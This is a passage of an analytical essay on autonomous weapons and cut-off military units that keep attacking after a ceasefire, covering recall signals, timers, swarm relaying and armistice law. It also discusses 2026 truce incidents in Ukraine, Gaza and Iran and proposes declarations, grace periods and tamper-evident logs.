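The best-documented attack of this kind killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A New York Times investigation, summarised by Hindustan Times, found that Russian operators had launched about six small fixed-wing drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres behind the front. One apparently aimed at propane tanks, which its software had been trained to recognise, but hit the wall of an apartment building near people who were sheltering there. Oleksiy Svirin, Roman Karpiy and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, died of their injuries.

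Investigators found video cameras in the wreckage but no antenna for communicating with an operator. Two of the drones contained a small commercial computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin. Its memory was not encrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images the drones used to navigate and the code that determined what they would attack. This evidence came through officials of Ukraine, a party to the war, but it is physical and specific.

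These drones had no antenna, so no recall could have reached them even without jamming. A drone this small probably cannot fly for much more than an hour, so the danger to a ceasefire comes mainly from launches just before the deadline. The drone's cheap computer also has a clock, so a programmer could have made it stop looking for targets after a set time at almost no cost.

The evidence for an earlier Ukrainian attack is much weaker. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that about two years earlier ten quadcopters had searched an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar with orders to destroy whatever they found. Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian article on the interview, reports that they flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes before switching to full autonomy, with no link or video. Piloted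 drones later found what Kokhanovskyy described as a couple of dead soldiers and a truck, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and its rules forbid full autonomy in the last stage of an attack. Without video, nobody can rule out that a shell or a piloted drone killed the men earlier. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest, because he wants the government to relax its rules and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). If his account is true, the quadcopters were dangerous until their batteries ran out, probably in well under an hour.

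### Drones that wait on the ground

Both armies in Ukraine also land small drones beside supply roads, where they wait with their motors off until a vehicle comes. A pilot usually watches through the camera and decides when to attack. Waiting uses far less power than flying, so a drone that can fly for only minutes may remain a threat for much longer.

Suppose a drone's battery holds 200 watt-hours and its motors draw 600 watts, enough for 20 minutes in the air. It lands with half the charge left. If its camera, computer and radio draw 10 watts, they will run for ten hours, or less if the drone saves some charge to take off again. If a vibration sensor drawing half a watt turns them on only when the ground shakes, the drone could wait more than eight days.

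If a pilot must make the final decision to attack, such a drone cannot attack once it loses the link, though its explosive is still dangerous. If its owner adds the software from the Zaporizhzhia drones, it becomes in effect an anti-vehicle mine that can fly to its target. The rules for scattered mines would then be a better guide than the rules for aircraft. Its owner would also have to record where it landed, because it may be hidden in grass and silent when the ceasefire begins.

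### A signal that says only whether the war is on

Leys illustrates the use of a faint radio signal with the example of a country at war in the South China Sea that has lost the satellites it uses to control its uncrewed submersibles. It still has very low frequency radio, which carries little information, so it tells them only whether hostilities continue. While hostilities continue, a submersible may attack an enemy destroyer it meets. Once the signal changes, it may fire only if the destroyer poses an immediate threat. Leys notes that directly controlling a weapon takes far more bandwidth than ordering it to hold its fire.

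Very low frequency radio (3 to 30 kilohertz) travels thousands of kilometres and reaches some way into seawater, which ordinary radio hardly penetrates, so a submersible can receive it without surfacing. An unsigned message would be easy to forge, so each one needs a digital signature, which typically takes 512 bits. With another 100 bits for the date and the name of the operation, the message would take about 12 seconds to send at 50 bits a second.

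Leys also expects the weapon to use this kind of link to report that the enemy has attacked. That would not work over very low frequency radio, because the transmitters need antennas far larger than any submersible. A submersible could receive the news this way, but it would have to come up and use another radio to reply. The shore stations are also large and few, so they are obvious targets. If the enemy bombs them, the submersible will hear nothing, so it needs a separate timer, as with a lease.

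The same idea could help small drones. A video link might carry two million bits a second. By taking a full minute to send the 612-bit recall, the same transmitter could put about 200,000 times as much energy into each bit. The recall may therefore get through jamming that ruins the picture, provided the drone has a receiver designed for slow signals.

The enemy also has a reason to help, because the drones would hit its own soldiers. The two governments could agree to leave one narrow frequency clear from the hour they sign, while both keep jamming everything else until the fighting stops. A channel too slow for piloting drones would give neither side much of an advantage. This would not have helped in Zaporizhzhia, where the drones had no equipment to receive a recall signal.

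### How a recall spreads through a swarm

Drones in a swarm exchange messages by radio, so a recall that reaches one of them can reach the rest. In 2025 Russia began using mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals, and it came to depend on them more after SpaceX cut off its troops' unauthorised Starlink terminals in February 2026. Chinese state television has shown one soldier controlling more than 200 drones, with software that lets them plan their own routes when jammed. Nobody outside China has verified this. If it is accurate, jamming or killing that soldier could leave 200 drones without a commander.

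In a simple relay scheme, a drone that receives a recall checks the signature, stores the message and repeats it to its neighbours, which do the same. Each recall has a serial number, so a drone ignores copies of one it already has. Suppose every drone with the recall passes it to one other, picked at random, once a second. Starting from one drone, the number with the recall roughly doubles each second at first. The spread slows near the end because most of the drones picked already have it. In a swarm of 100 drones all within range of one another, the recall usually takes 10 to 15 seconds to reach the last one.

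Each drone that receives the recall should stop attacking immediately but stay in the air for a few minutes to repeat the message. A drone on the ground has a short radio range, so if the first few landed right away, they could break the relay chain before the recall reached the others.

Hills, distance or jamming can split a swarm. If 60 drones divide into groups of 40 and 20 and the recall reaches only the 20, the other 40 will go on attacking. They may also count the missing 20 as shot down and take over their targets, since armies buy swarms partly for their ability to keep working after losses.

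When two parts of a swarm meet again after losing contact, some drones may hold an attack order and others a recall. The recall will prevail if headquarters numbers its orders and programs every drone to obey the highest number it has received. If the attack order is number 17 and the recall is number 18, the drones will follow 18 regardless of the size of the groups or whichever message arrives first. With a majority vote, 40 drones holding the old order would outvote 20 holding the new one. If each drone obeyed the last message it received, the 20 could start attacking again when the 40 passed them the old order.

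Numbering orders so that drones obey the newest one fails if two people can give orders. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave tactical directions in flight to an uncrewed American jet, whose software carried them out. If a pilot like this were out of contact when a ceasefire began, his swarm could receive the recall and, a minute later, a new attack order he gave in good faith. The swarm would obey his order because it was genuine and newer than the recall. The recall would therefore have to cancel his authority as well as his earlier orders, so that only headquarters could restart the swarm.

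When a computer system splits into parts that cannot communicate, designers sometimes let only a part with a majority of the machines continue, so that two parts cannot act separately. In a swarm of 60 drones, a group would need at least 31 members in contact to continue. If the swarm split into groups of 40 and 20, the rule would stop the 20 but let the 40 continue, even if their orders were out of date. An enemy that shot down 30 drones would also stop all the others. A lease, which expires unless headquarters renews it, is simpler because it stops any group that loses contact with headquarters, however large.

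### A thousand weapons

Repeating a broadcast cannot reach weapons whose receivers are broken. In an invented example, an army has 1,000 weapons in the field, 50 of them with dead receivers. Each broadcast reaches 90 per cent of the rest, and every weapon also has a timer that works 99 per cent of the time.

| Recall broadcasts | Weapons still active | Average number still active once the timers have run out |
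|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 | 145 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 51 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.5 |

The first broadcast stops 855 of the 950 weapons that can receive it, and the second and third stop nearly all the rest. Further broadcasts would not stop the other 50, which cannot receive them. The timer stops nearly all of those 50 because it does not depend on the receiver. After three broadcasts and the timer, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one weapon remains active. The broadcasts are still worth sending because the timer alone would leave ten weapons active, and because they stop most weapons sooner.

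The result depends on receivers and timers failing for unrelated reasons. If water got into 50 weapons and ruined both parts in ten, those ten would stay active whatever the army did, unless the water had also ruined the firing circuit. Engineers should therefore keep the timer and receiver on separate circuits. The 99 per cent assumption is also demanding, since some mines have fallen far short of their official reliability.

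Radio could recall more than 50 of the swarm's weapons if some of the others had lost only their long-range receiver. If 30 of the 50 that missed the recall could still receive signals from nearby weapons, relaying it would leave only 20 for the timers to stop.

### Whether a machine should work out that the war is over

A weapon without a working receiver might still have cameras or microphones. It could in principle detect that nobody has fired for weeks, that warships have switched their lights on, or that ferries are running again. Engineers could program it to stop once it had enough of this evidence of peace, even if its timer had not run out or had failed. Waddell and Onoda both had accurate newspapers, and a weapon that weighed such evidence properly would have stopped sooner than either of them.

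But the signs are ambiguous. A strait may be quiet because the war is over or because the enemy is using another route, and a camera cannot show whether a ceasefire covers this part of the sea. Small errors also add up over a long patrol. If each submersible had a 1 per cent chance each day of wrongly concluding that the war was over and shutting down for good, about 60 per cent of a fleet would have stopped by mistake within 90 days.

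Military software has already made serious mistakes of this general kind. Leys recounts that American Patriot missile batteries mistook American or British jets for hostile targets three times during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Pentagon review criticised the largely automatic system, which its operators had learned to trust. Recognising a jet is easier than recognising that a war has ended, because engineers can collect thousands of recordings of jets but very few of wars ending.

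An enemy would also try to deceive the weapon, for example by switching on its ships' lights, keeping its guns quiet and broadcasting false news while a convoy passed through the strait. Leys quotes a 2017 warning by Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, that people can feed neural networks false data that a human observer cannot see, and that there was then no known effective defence. A signed recall is much harder to fake than these signs of peace.

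Leys argues that wrongly holding fire does less harm than wrongly firing. By the same reasoning, a weapon's makers could let it decide from its own evidence to stop attacking, but never to resume attacking or extend its authority. An enemy that faked a peace would then gain roughly what it gains by jamming, a pause in the attacks, which matters most when the weapon is guarding a strait.

A more modest rule would make the weapon look harder for orders when it detected signs of peace. A submersible that had detected no warships for two weeks could come up to listen every two hours instead of every twelve, or try its satellite antenna again. If the war were still on, it would run a somewhat greater risk of discovery, but could receive a renewal and return to its patrol. If the war were over, it would be more likely to receive the recall. A weapon whose receivers were all dead would still depend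 on its timer.

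## Judging attacks made after the deadline

If a torpedo hits a warship on the second night of a ceasefire, the crew cannot tell whether the submarine missed the recall or its government ordered the attack. The attack looks like a broken promise to their own government. Ministers may have only hours to decide whether to shoot back, long before anyone can find the submarine or question its captain.

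If the attacked side treats an honest error as treachery, it restarts a war that both sides had agreed to stop. If it accepts a false excuse, the enemy goes unpunished and learns that the excuse works. A quick denial from the other government is weak evidence, because a government that has lost contact with a unit may not know what the unit did.

### What the armistice rules allow

Under Article 40 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, a serious violation of an armistice by one party entitles the other to denounce the armistice and, in urgent cases, to resume fighting at once. If private persons break the terms on their own initiative, Article 41 allows the injured side only to demand their punishment or, if necessary, compensation.

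A cut-off unit fits neither article well. Its members are soldiers following the last order they received, not private persons acting on their own initiative. But their government did not decide to break the armistice either. Article 3 of the Convention, reprinted on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, at least settles who pays. It makes a warring state responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", with no exception for soldiers who had not heard of the armistice.

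Article 40 allows, but does not require, the injured government to end the armistice after a serious violation. After a single attack by a unit that had not heard about the armistice, the government could claim compensation and keep the armistice in force. Keeping it in force would be harder to justify after a second attack by the same unit.

The jurist Francis Lieber wrote the Lieber Code for the Union Army in 1863. Under its Article 139, an armistice bound the warring sides from the agreed day, but officers were responsible for breaking it only from the day they received official information that it existed. A state could therefore be in breach even though its officer had done nothing wrong.

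### Ships taken in ignorance of peace

Courts had to decide who paid for the damage when a navy kept fighting after a peace. In 1783, after hostilities had ended, British warships destroyed the American ship Mentor off the Delaware. Neither side's crew knew the war was over. The Mentor's owner later sued the admiral who had commanded the British station, and Sir William Scott, judge of the High Court of Admiralty in London, heard the case in 1799.

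Scott dismissed the claim because the admiral had not taken part in the attack and the person to sue was the one who did the damage. He added that a government that places an area under peace must take care to notify its forces there. If it does not, and an officer breaks the peace in ignorance, the officer should be "borne harmless" at that government's expense.

Scott did not need this principle to decide the case, and the Mentor's owner got nothing from the suit. The principle is still a sensible way to divide the loss. The victim can claim compensation, the captain is not ruined for obeying his orders, and the state pays because only it could have sent word sooner. An autonomous submersible has no captain to sue, so the state would pay directly, which would give it a financial reason to install a reliable timer.

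Attacks were harder to judge when the captain had heard unofficially that the war was ending. The peace preliminaries of 1801 between Britain and France allowed five months for the fighting to stop in the most distant seas. By the usual account, the French privateer Bellone captured the British ship Swineherd within that time, although the Swineherd carried a printed British proclamation of the peace. A French prize court let the captors keep the ship because an enemy proclamation, without word from France, did not prove that the war was ending. Such a rule protects captains from forged news, as Bathurst's instructions to Pakenham did, but it also rewards captains who avoid confirming true news.

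The Treaty of Ghent's timetable made the return of captured ships depend only on the date and the ship's position, regardless of what the captor knew about the peace. Modern ceasefires seldom have such an exact rule.

### Ukraine: four pauses in 2026

On Friday 8 May 2026 Russia and Ukraine agreed to a US-mediated ceasefire from 9 to 11 May. *Ukraine and Russia fight on despite US-mediated ceasefire* (Pruchnicka and Papachristou, Reuters, 2026) reports that the Russian defence ministry had counted 23,802 Ukrainian violations by Monday. Ukraine's General Staff counted 180 clashes along the front in 24 hours, and 38 new Russian assaults by Monday afternoon. Each army described its own fire as a response to the other's.

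The totals cannot be compared, because a ministry that counts every shot will report more than one that counts clashes. Neither side claimed that its units had not heard about the truce. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Russia had held back from large missile and air attacks while its infantry kept assaulting. Russian forces had evidently received some orders to hold fire, or had chosen to act as if they had. A new assault two days into a truce requires plans, ammunition and usually a superior's approval, so ignorance of the truce is a poor explanation for 38 of them.

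In September there was confusion within the Ukrainian army over whether it had been ordered to hold fire. According to UNN's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine received an order for a "silence regime"* (2026), sources in several brigades reported an order to stop firing along the line of contact from midnight on 5 September until 23:59 on 8 September. American envoys were due in Moscow and Kyiv then. The Ukrainian news site ZAXID.NET reported that a source in the president's office denied any such order existed.

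Other units gave different versions. Censor.NET's *Armed Forces of Ukraine are carrying out specified tasks for defense* (2026) collected several:

| Unit | What its commander or sources reported |
|---|---|
| "North" operational-tactical group | The command had received an order to hold fire from that morning |
| Two brigades in the Donetsk region | No ceasefire |
| A brigade in the north of the Kharkiv region | No ceasefire |
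| 1st Separate Assault Regiment | An order not to strike deep targets, but no limits on fighting at the front |

The armed forces' communications directorate then announced that operations were continuing in full, because a one-sided ceasefire would endanger Ukrainian soldiers. Kyrylo Budanov, head of the president's office, said that Ukraine had offered the ceasefire to Vladimir Putin personally and that Russia had not responded.

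If a Donetsk brigade had shelled Russian positions on 5 September, it would have broken no agreement, since Russia had accepted none. But a Russian officer who had heard that the "North" group had orders to stop could reasonably have taken the shelling for a breach, even though the brigade had no such order. An investigator has to find out what orders a particular unit received, because an army's orders may differ between sectors.

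The October energy ceasefire raised the question of whether governments themselves had been notified. On Sunday 11 October, President Donald Trump posted that both parties had agreed to a ceasefire covering energy sites, effective immediately. A Ukrainian official told CNN, "We just read it as you did" (Scripps News, *Trump claims Ukraine and Russia have agreed to energy ceasefire*, 2026). Zelensky called it news to him but said that Ukraine supported it (The Irish Times, *Ukraine backs Trump's energy 'ceasefire'. But is Russia on board?*, 2026). Russia hit a power plant in Kharkiv that evening. Zelensky remarked that Putin evidently did not read Trump's social network (Maynes, *Trump announced a partial Russia-Ukraine ceasefire. Did either country know about it?*, 2026).

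It is unclear whether Russia had known in advance. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said on 12 and 13 October only that contacts were continuing. On 13 October the Russian defence ministry said it had struck no energy sites overnight, the news agency UNIAN reported, citing Reuters. Zelensky said that Ukraine had stopped attacking refineries for two days while Russia hit six energy sites in 24 hours, according to the Greek news site Newsbomb. On 14 October the ministry admitted new strikes on energy sites in Kyiv and the Kyiv and Kharkiv regions. Peskov now argued, according to the Belarusian news site Charter97, that Russia could not be in breach because nobody had specified the terms.

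He had a point about the terms. The announcement did not define an energy site, name anyone to report a breach to, or set an hour beyond "immediately", and the two governments had published no text. These gaps might excuse the strike on Kharkiv on the first evening. They do not excuse the strikes of 14 October in the same way, because Moscow had by then had three days to accept the ceasefire, reject it or ask for details. From 12 October at the latest, the Kremlin was being evasive rather than acting out of ignorance.

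The local truce at Oleshky, a ruined town on the Russian-held bank of the Dnipro, was much better prepared. It ran from 3 a.m. on 27 October to late on 1 November so that aid could enter and residents could leave. *Ukraine Regretting White House-Brokered Temporary Ceasefire In Strategic Riverside Town Of Oleshky* (Altman, 2026) reports that Melania Trump, the American president's wife, negotiated it with both governments. The Ukrainian delegation tried out drone surveillance, and officers on the two sides spoke directly. Hans Boserup, a lawyer who writes about the war, reports that one monitor from each side checked compliance, and that on the last evening both sides agreed nobody had violated the truce.

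UNN's *The Russians used the humanitarian ceasefire in Oleshky to rotate troops* (2026) reported that the next day Ukraine's General Staff accused Russia of using the pause to rotate troops, fortify positions, extend its anti-drone protection along the roads and bring up ammunition. A Ukrainian brigade commander estimated the Russian reinforcements at more than 1,000 people. Altman could not verify the Ukrainian claims, and Russia had not commented on them.

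Boserup thinks the monitors and the General Staff could both be right. The agreement stopped the firing but did not clearly ban reinforcement, and the older law usually lets each side move and resupply behind its own lines unless the text forbids it. If so, Ukraine was objecting to the terms it had negotiated, not to a breach. The monitors still produced an account of the firing that both sides accepted, which the larger truce in May had lacked.

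### Hamas fighters in Rafah

When the ceasefire in Gaza began on 10 October 2025, a group of Hamas fighters was still in tunnels under Rafah, in an area Israel continued to hold. On 19 October militants attacked Israeli troops there and killed two soldiers. Israel called the attack a violation and carried out air strikes across Gaza that killed dozens of people.

Hamas's armed wing, the Qassam Brigades, answered the same day in a statement on its website. It said it was committed to the ceasefire everywhere in Gaza and knew nothing of any clashes in Rafah. It said it had lost contact with its remaining groups there when the war resumed in March, did not know whether their members were alive, and so had no connection with events in the area.

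The claim is plausible, because Israeli troops had held the ground above the tunnels for months, but "no information since March" is too strong. Four days earlier, on 15 October, Al-Qassam Brigades had published *تفجير عين نفق في قوة صهيونية راجلة يرافقها 5 من العملاء*, a communiqué describing an ambush in eastern Rafah on 27 July. Its source was fighters who had since returned from the front, so Hamas had received news from people who had been fighting in Rafah after March. These may have been different men from those still underground, so the communiqué does not prove that Hamas could reach the men underground in October.

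The timing also counts against Hamas. If it knew in early October that it could not reach these men, it could have told the mediators before the ceasefire started, but it told the public only after the attack. In November, according to TRT World's *'No surrender'*, it blamed Israel for clashes with "our fighters in Rafah who are defending themselves", no longer describing them as people with whom it had no connection.

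Talks failed to get an estimated nearly 200 trapped Hamas fighters out. Hamas asked the mediators for safe passage to the areas it controlled, but Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu refused. Israel's military chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, said the fighters could leave in exchange for the remains of an Israeli soldier killed in 2014, then said two days later that there would be no deal. Washington and other mediators proposed that the fighters disarm in return for passage. *Izraelska vojska objavila da je ubila četrdesetak boraca Hamasa*, a Reuters report carried by Avaz, described the collapse of the talks and Israel's announcement that its troops had killed about 40 of the trapped fighters. Others had come out and either surrendered or died fighting.

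Israel had reason to distrust the excuse, since armed men under its positions were a danger whether or not they had heard about the ceasefire. But once the talks failed, the fighters could not stop without being captured or killed, and those who knew about the ceasefire had little reason to believe it covered them. Some were still there months later. Mediafax's *Forțele israeliene au ucis patru militanți în Gaza*, another copy of a Reuters report, describes a later attack on Israeli troops that Israel also called a violation. By then, Israeli fire had killed at least 580 Palestinians since the ceasefire, according to Gaza's health ministry, and militants had killed four Israeli soldiers, according to Israel.

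Hamas is not a state and never joined the Hague Convention, so the articles on armistices are only a guide. Article 40 would have let Israel resume the war if the attack of 19 October was a serious violation by Hamas. The article does not obviously cover strikes on people far from Rafah by a side that says the armistice is still in force.

### Iranian units with instructions given in advance

In early March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian strikes hit the port of Duqm in Oman, which was mediating. Mishra's *‘Not our choice’* reports that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera this was not the government's choice. He said Iranian units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions they had received in advance.

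Araghchi said this five weeks before the ceasefire, so he did not invent it to excuse what happened afterwards, though he was excusing an attack on a friendly country. He added that Iran's leaders had already told the forces to be careful about their targets. If that warning reached the isolated units, an order to stop could have reached them too.

Trump announced a two-week ceasefire at about 6:30 p.m. Washington time on 7 April but did not say what time it would start. Two hours later Iranian state television reported that the Supreme Leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had ordered every branch of the military to stop firing. Ada Derana's *Missile attacks reported across Gulf and Israel after ceasefire announced* (2026), a reprint of a CNN report, explained that the order might arrive late because Iran's regional commanders worked with some autonomy from target lists drawn up beforehand.

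Kuwait reported a wave of 28 drones from eight o'clock that morning, Kuwait time, some aimed at oil, power and desalination plants, according to Shafaq News' *Fragile truce* (2026). That was four and a half hours after the report of Khamenei's order. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour would cover about 800 kilometres in that time, much more than the distance from Iran to Kuwait, so crews probably launched most of these drones after the order.

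The United Arab Emirates counted 17 ballistic missiles and 35 drones on 8 April, according to OpIndia's *Missiles continue to fly in West Asia after ceasefire was announced* (2026). That figure is harder to use because the day began in the Emirates two and a half hours before Trump's announcement, so the total may include missiles that Iran fired while the war was still on. The Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reported that Qatar intercepted seven more ballistic missiles.

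Iran's forces claimed neither the attack on Kuwait nor the one on the Emirates. Units that had not yet received Khamenei's order could have launched them, which fits what Araghchi had described. But he had also said that Iran would stop only if attacks on it stopped, and several explosions hit a refinery in southern Iran the same day, so the launches may have been retaliation. Comparing when each unit launched with when it received the order would probably show which explanation is right. Iran has those records, and the ceasefire as announced included no procedure for requesting them.

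Whichever is true, Iran should pay for the damage. Its government gave distant commanders lists of targets and freedom to work through them, and could have foreseen that their attacks would be slow to stop.

### What ceasefire research finds

Virginia Page Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) examined ceasefires in wars between states and estimated the risk, at any given moment, that fighting would resume if it had not already. Peace lasted longer after stronger agreements, even after allowing for how decisive and destructive the war had been and how the two sides compared in strength. Useful terms included demilitarised zones, peacekeepers and joint commissions to settle disputes. Fortna argues that this is partly because such terms help governments manage accidents. An attack by a force that has not heard the war is over is one such accident.

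Governments that sincerely want peace may also be more willing to accept monitors, and controlling for the war's outcome cannot fully remove that effect. Still, the finding fits Oleshky, where limited monitoring produced an agreed record.

A dataset by Govinda Clayton and colleagues lists 2,202 ceasefires in 109 civil conflicts between 1989 and 2020, or about 20 per conflict, so a typical ceasefire does not end the war. Peter Rudloff and Michael Findley found in 2016 that civil wars were more likely to start again if an armed group had splintered. A splinter group has its own leaders, who may reject the peace, so it is more like a unit that deliberately refuses to stop than one with a broken radio. This finding is a reason to ask whether an attacker rejected the peace or had not heard of it, but it does not show how long to wait for a late unit.

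### Declaring the units that may still fire

The simplest improvement would be for each side to disclose its cut-off units before the ceasefire starts. It would list the forces it cannot reach and the mines and other weapons that are still armed, with the area each might be in and when its authority or battery will run out. If Hamas had given the mediators such a list on 9 October 2025, its account ten days later would have been much easier to believe.

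Commanders will not want the list to tell the enemy where their submarines are, so they can split it in two. The open part gives only a broad area to avoid and the latest hour at which it could be dangerous. The sealed part gives types, numbers and last known positions. The owner hands over only a digital fingerprint of each sealed entry, a short number that a standard program calculates from the text. If the entry includes some random characters to prevent guessing, nobody can work it out from the fingerprint. After an attack, the owner reveals only the relevant entry, and anyone can check it against the fingerprint to confirm that the owner has not altered it.

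Sealed entries also stop a government from inventing a lost unit after an attack. A government could still invent one beforehand, so the two sides should agree on a maximum number of entries.

If a unit on the open list is in territory the other side controls, the agreement should let a messenger through and promise the unit a way out. Otherwise the side that holds the ground will hunt the unit, the unit will defend itself, and each side will report a violation by the other.

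After an attack, the two headquarters would first ask each other over a hotline whose unit it was, whether it is on the list, and what will make it stop. Whoever answers needs the authority to send a recall at once, without waiting for a minister to approve a statement. Wahidullah Noorzai, a writer on field strategy whom Boserup quotes, would have both sides report serious incidents immediately, make a preliminary assessment within six hours and reach a formal finding within 24 hours where the evidence allows. He would also set the consequences in advance and never accept suspicion alone as a reason to resume firing.

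These times suit a strip of river that both sides can watch with drones. They are too short when a submersible has sunk a ship in deep water, where a search for the wreck may take weeks. In that case, the six-hour assessment could settle only whether the attacker was on the list and whether the owner was helping, and a later inquiry could settle the rest. That inquiry should still be much faster than the Geneva tribunal, which ruled on the Shenandoah seven years after her last capture.

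### A grace period and its abuse

A grace period is a fixed period of a few days after the deadline during which the injured side agrees not to resume the war over an attack by a declared unit. That side gives up no other rights. The attack is still a breach, the owner still pays for the damage, and people under attack may still defend themselves. The grace period should last as long as the longest timer on the list or, for soldiers, as long as a messenger needs to find them.

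The obvious danger is that a government uses the period after the deadline for attacks it has planned, and blames them on units it cannot reach. It could sink a valuable ship on the second day, express regret and pay compensation that may be worth less to it than sinking the ship. It could also exaggerate how many units it has lost contact with, to have more excuses.

Several terms would make this less attractive. The protection should cover only declared units, in their declared areas, using their declared weapons. The owner should pay in full whether or not it knew of the attack, so that claiming ignorance saves no money. It should also give back any ground it took. The period should end early if the owner refuses to help stop the unit.

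A cap on the number of attacks, which the two sides can base on the list, would help most. In the invented fleet of 20 submersibles with 72-hour terms, the chance of at least one attack after the ceasefire was about 45 per cent, so a single sinking is weak evidence of intent. The chance of four or more was about 0.3 per cent. The agreement could therefore treat a fourth attack as deliberate unless the owner proves otherwise. A government could still order one or two attacks and pass them off as accidents, so both sides should keep ships they could not bear to lose out of the declared area until the period ends.

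### Evidence and machine logs

Investigators can rarely prove what a distant commander knew, but they can look for facts that are more likely under one explanation than the other. No fact in this table is decisive on its own, and a careful liar could stage some of them.

| Question | Suggests that the unit had not heard | Suggests a deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|
| When did the owner report the unit lost? | Before the attack | Only afterwards |
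| What did neighbouring units do? | Stopped on time | Attacked as well |
| What was the target? | One that the old orders covered | One that appeared after the deadline |
| Did the owner try to reach the unit? | Its records show repeated attempts | It has no records |
| What happened once word arrived? | The attacks stopped | They continued |

An autonomous weapon's log can be better evidence than the testimony of a human commander, who may lie about what he had heard. The log should record each message the weapon received, with its signature and time. It should also record when the weapon's authority to attack ran out, the software version, and the sensor data that led to the attack. If the last valid message is a renewal from before the ceasefire, the weapon was following a stale order. If the log contains a signed recall from the day before the attack, either the software was faulty or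 somebody overrode it.

The owner would have a reason to edit the log. Engineers can make this harder by including in every entry a fingerprint of the one before, so that anyone who changes an old entry has to recalculate all the later ones. If the weapon also sends the newest fingerprint to a neutral whenever it has a link, the owner cannot secretly change any entry made before then. But if the weapon has sent nothing since before the ceasefire, the neutral will have no fingerprint covering the attack, and investigators would depend on recovering the machine before its owner does.

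Many weapons destroy their own logs when they strike. For these, the owner should have to keep a record of the launch time, the orders loaded and the expiry hour, and deposit a digital fingerprint of that record before take-off. Headquarters should also keep a record of every recall it sent, since a weapon's log shows only the recalls that arrived. Without both records, investigators may have the same problem as the American team that could not establish whether USS Liberty had received an order, because her records were gone.

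Armies will resist handing over data that show how their weapons recognise targets. A neutral examiner could instead read the weapon's log, answer a short list of agreed questions, such as when the last valid message arrived and whether the weapon's authority had expired, and keep the rest secret. The agreement should set a deadline for delivering the log, perhaps 72 hours after recovery. It should also treat a missing log as evidence against the owner, because otherwise a government could benefit from losing an incriminating one.
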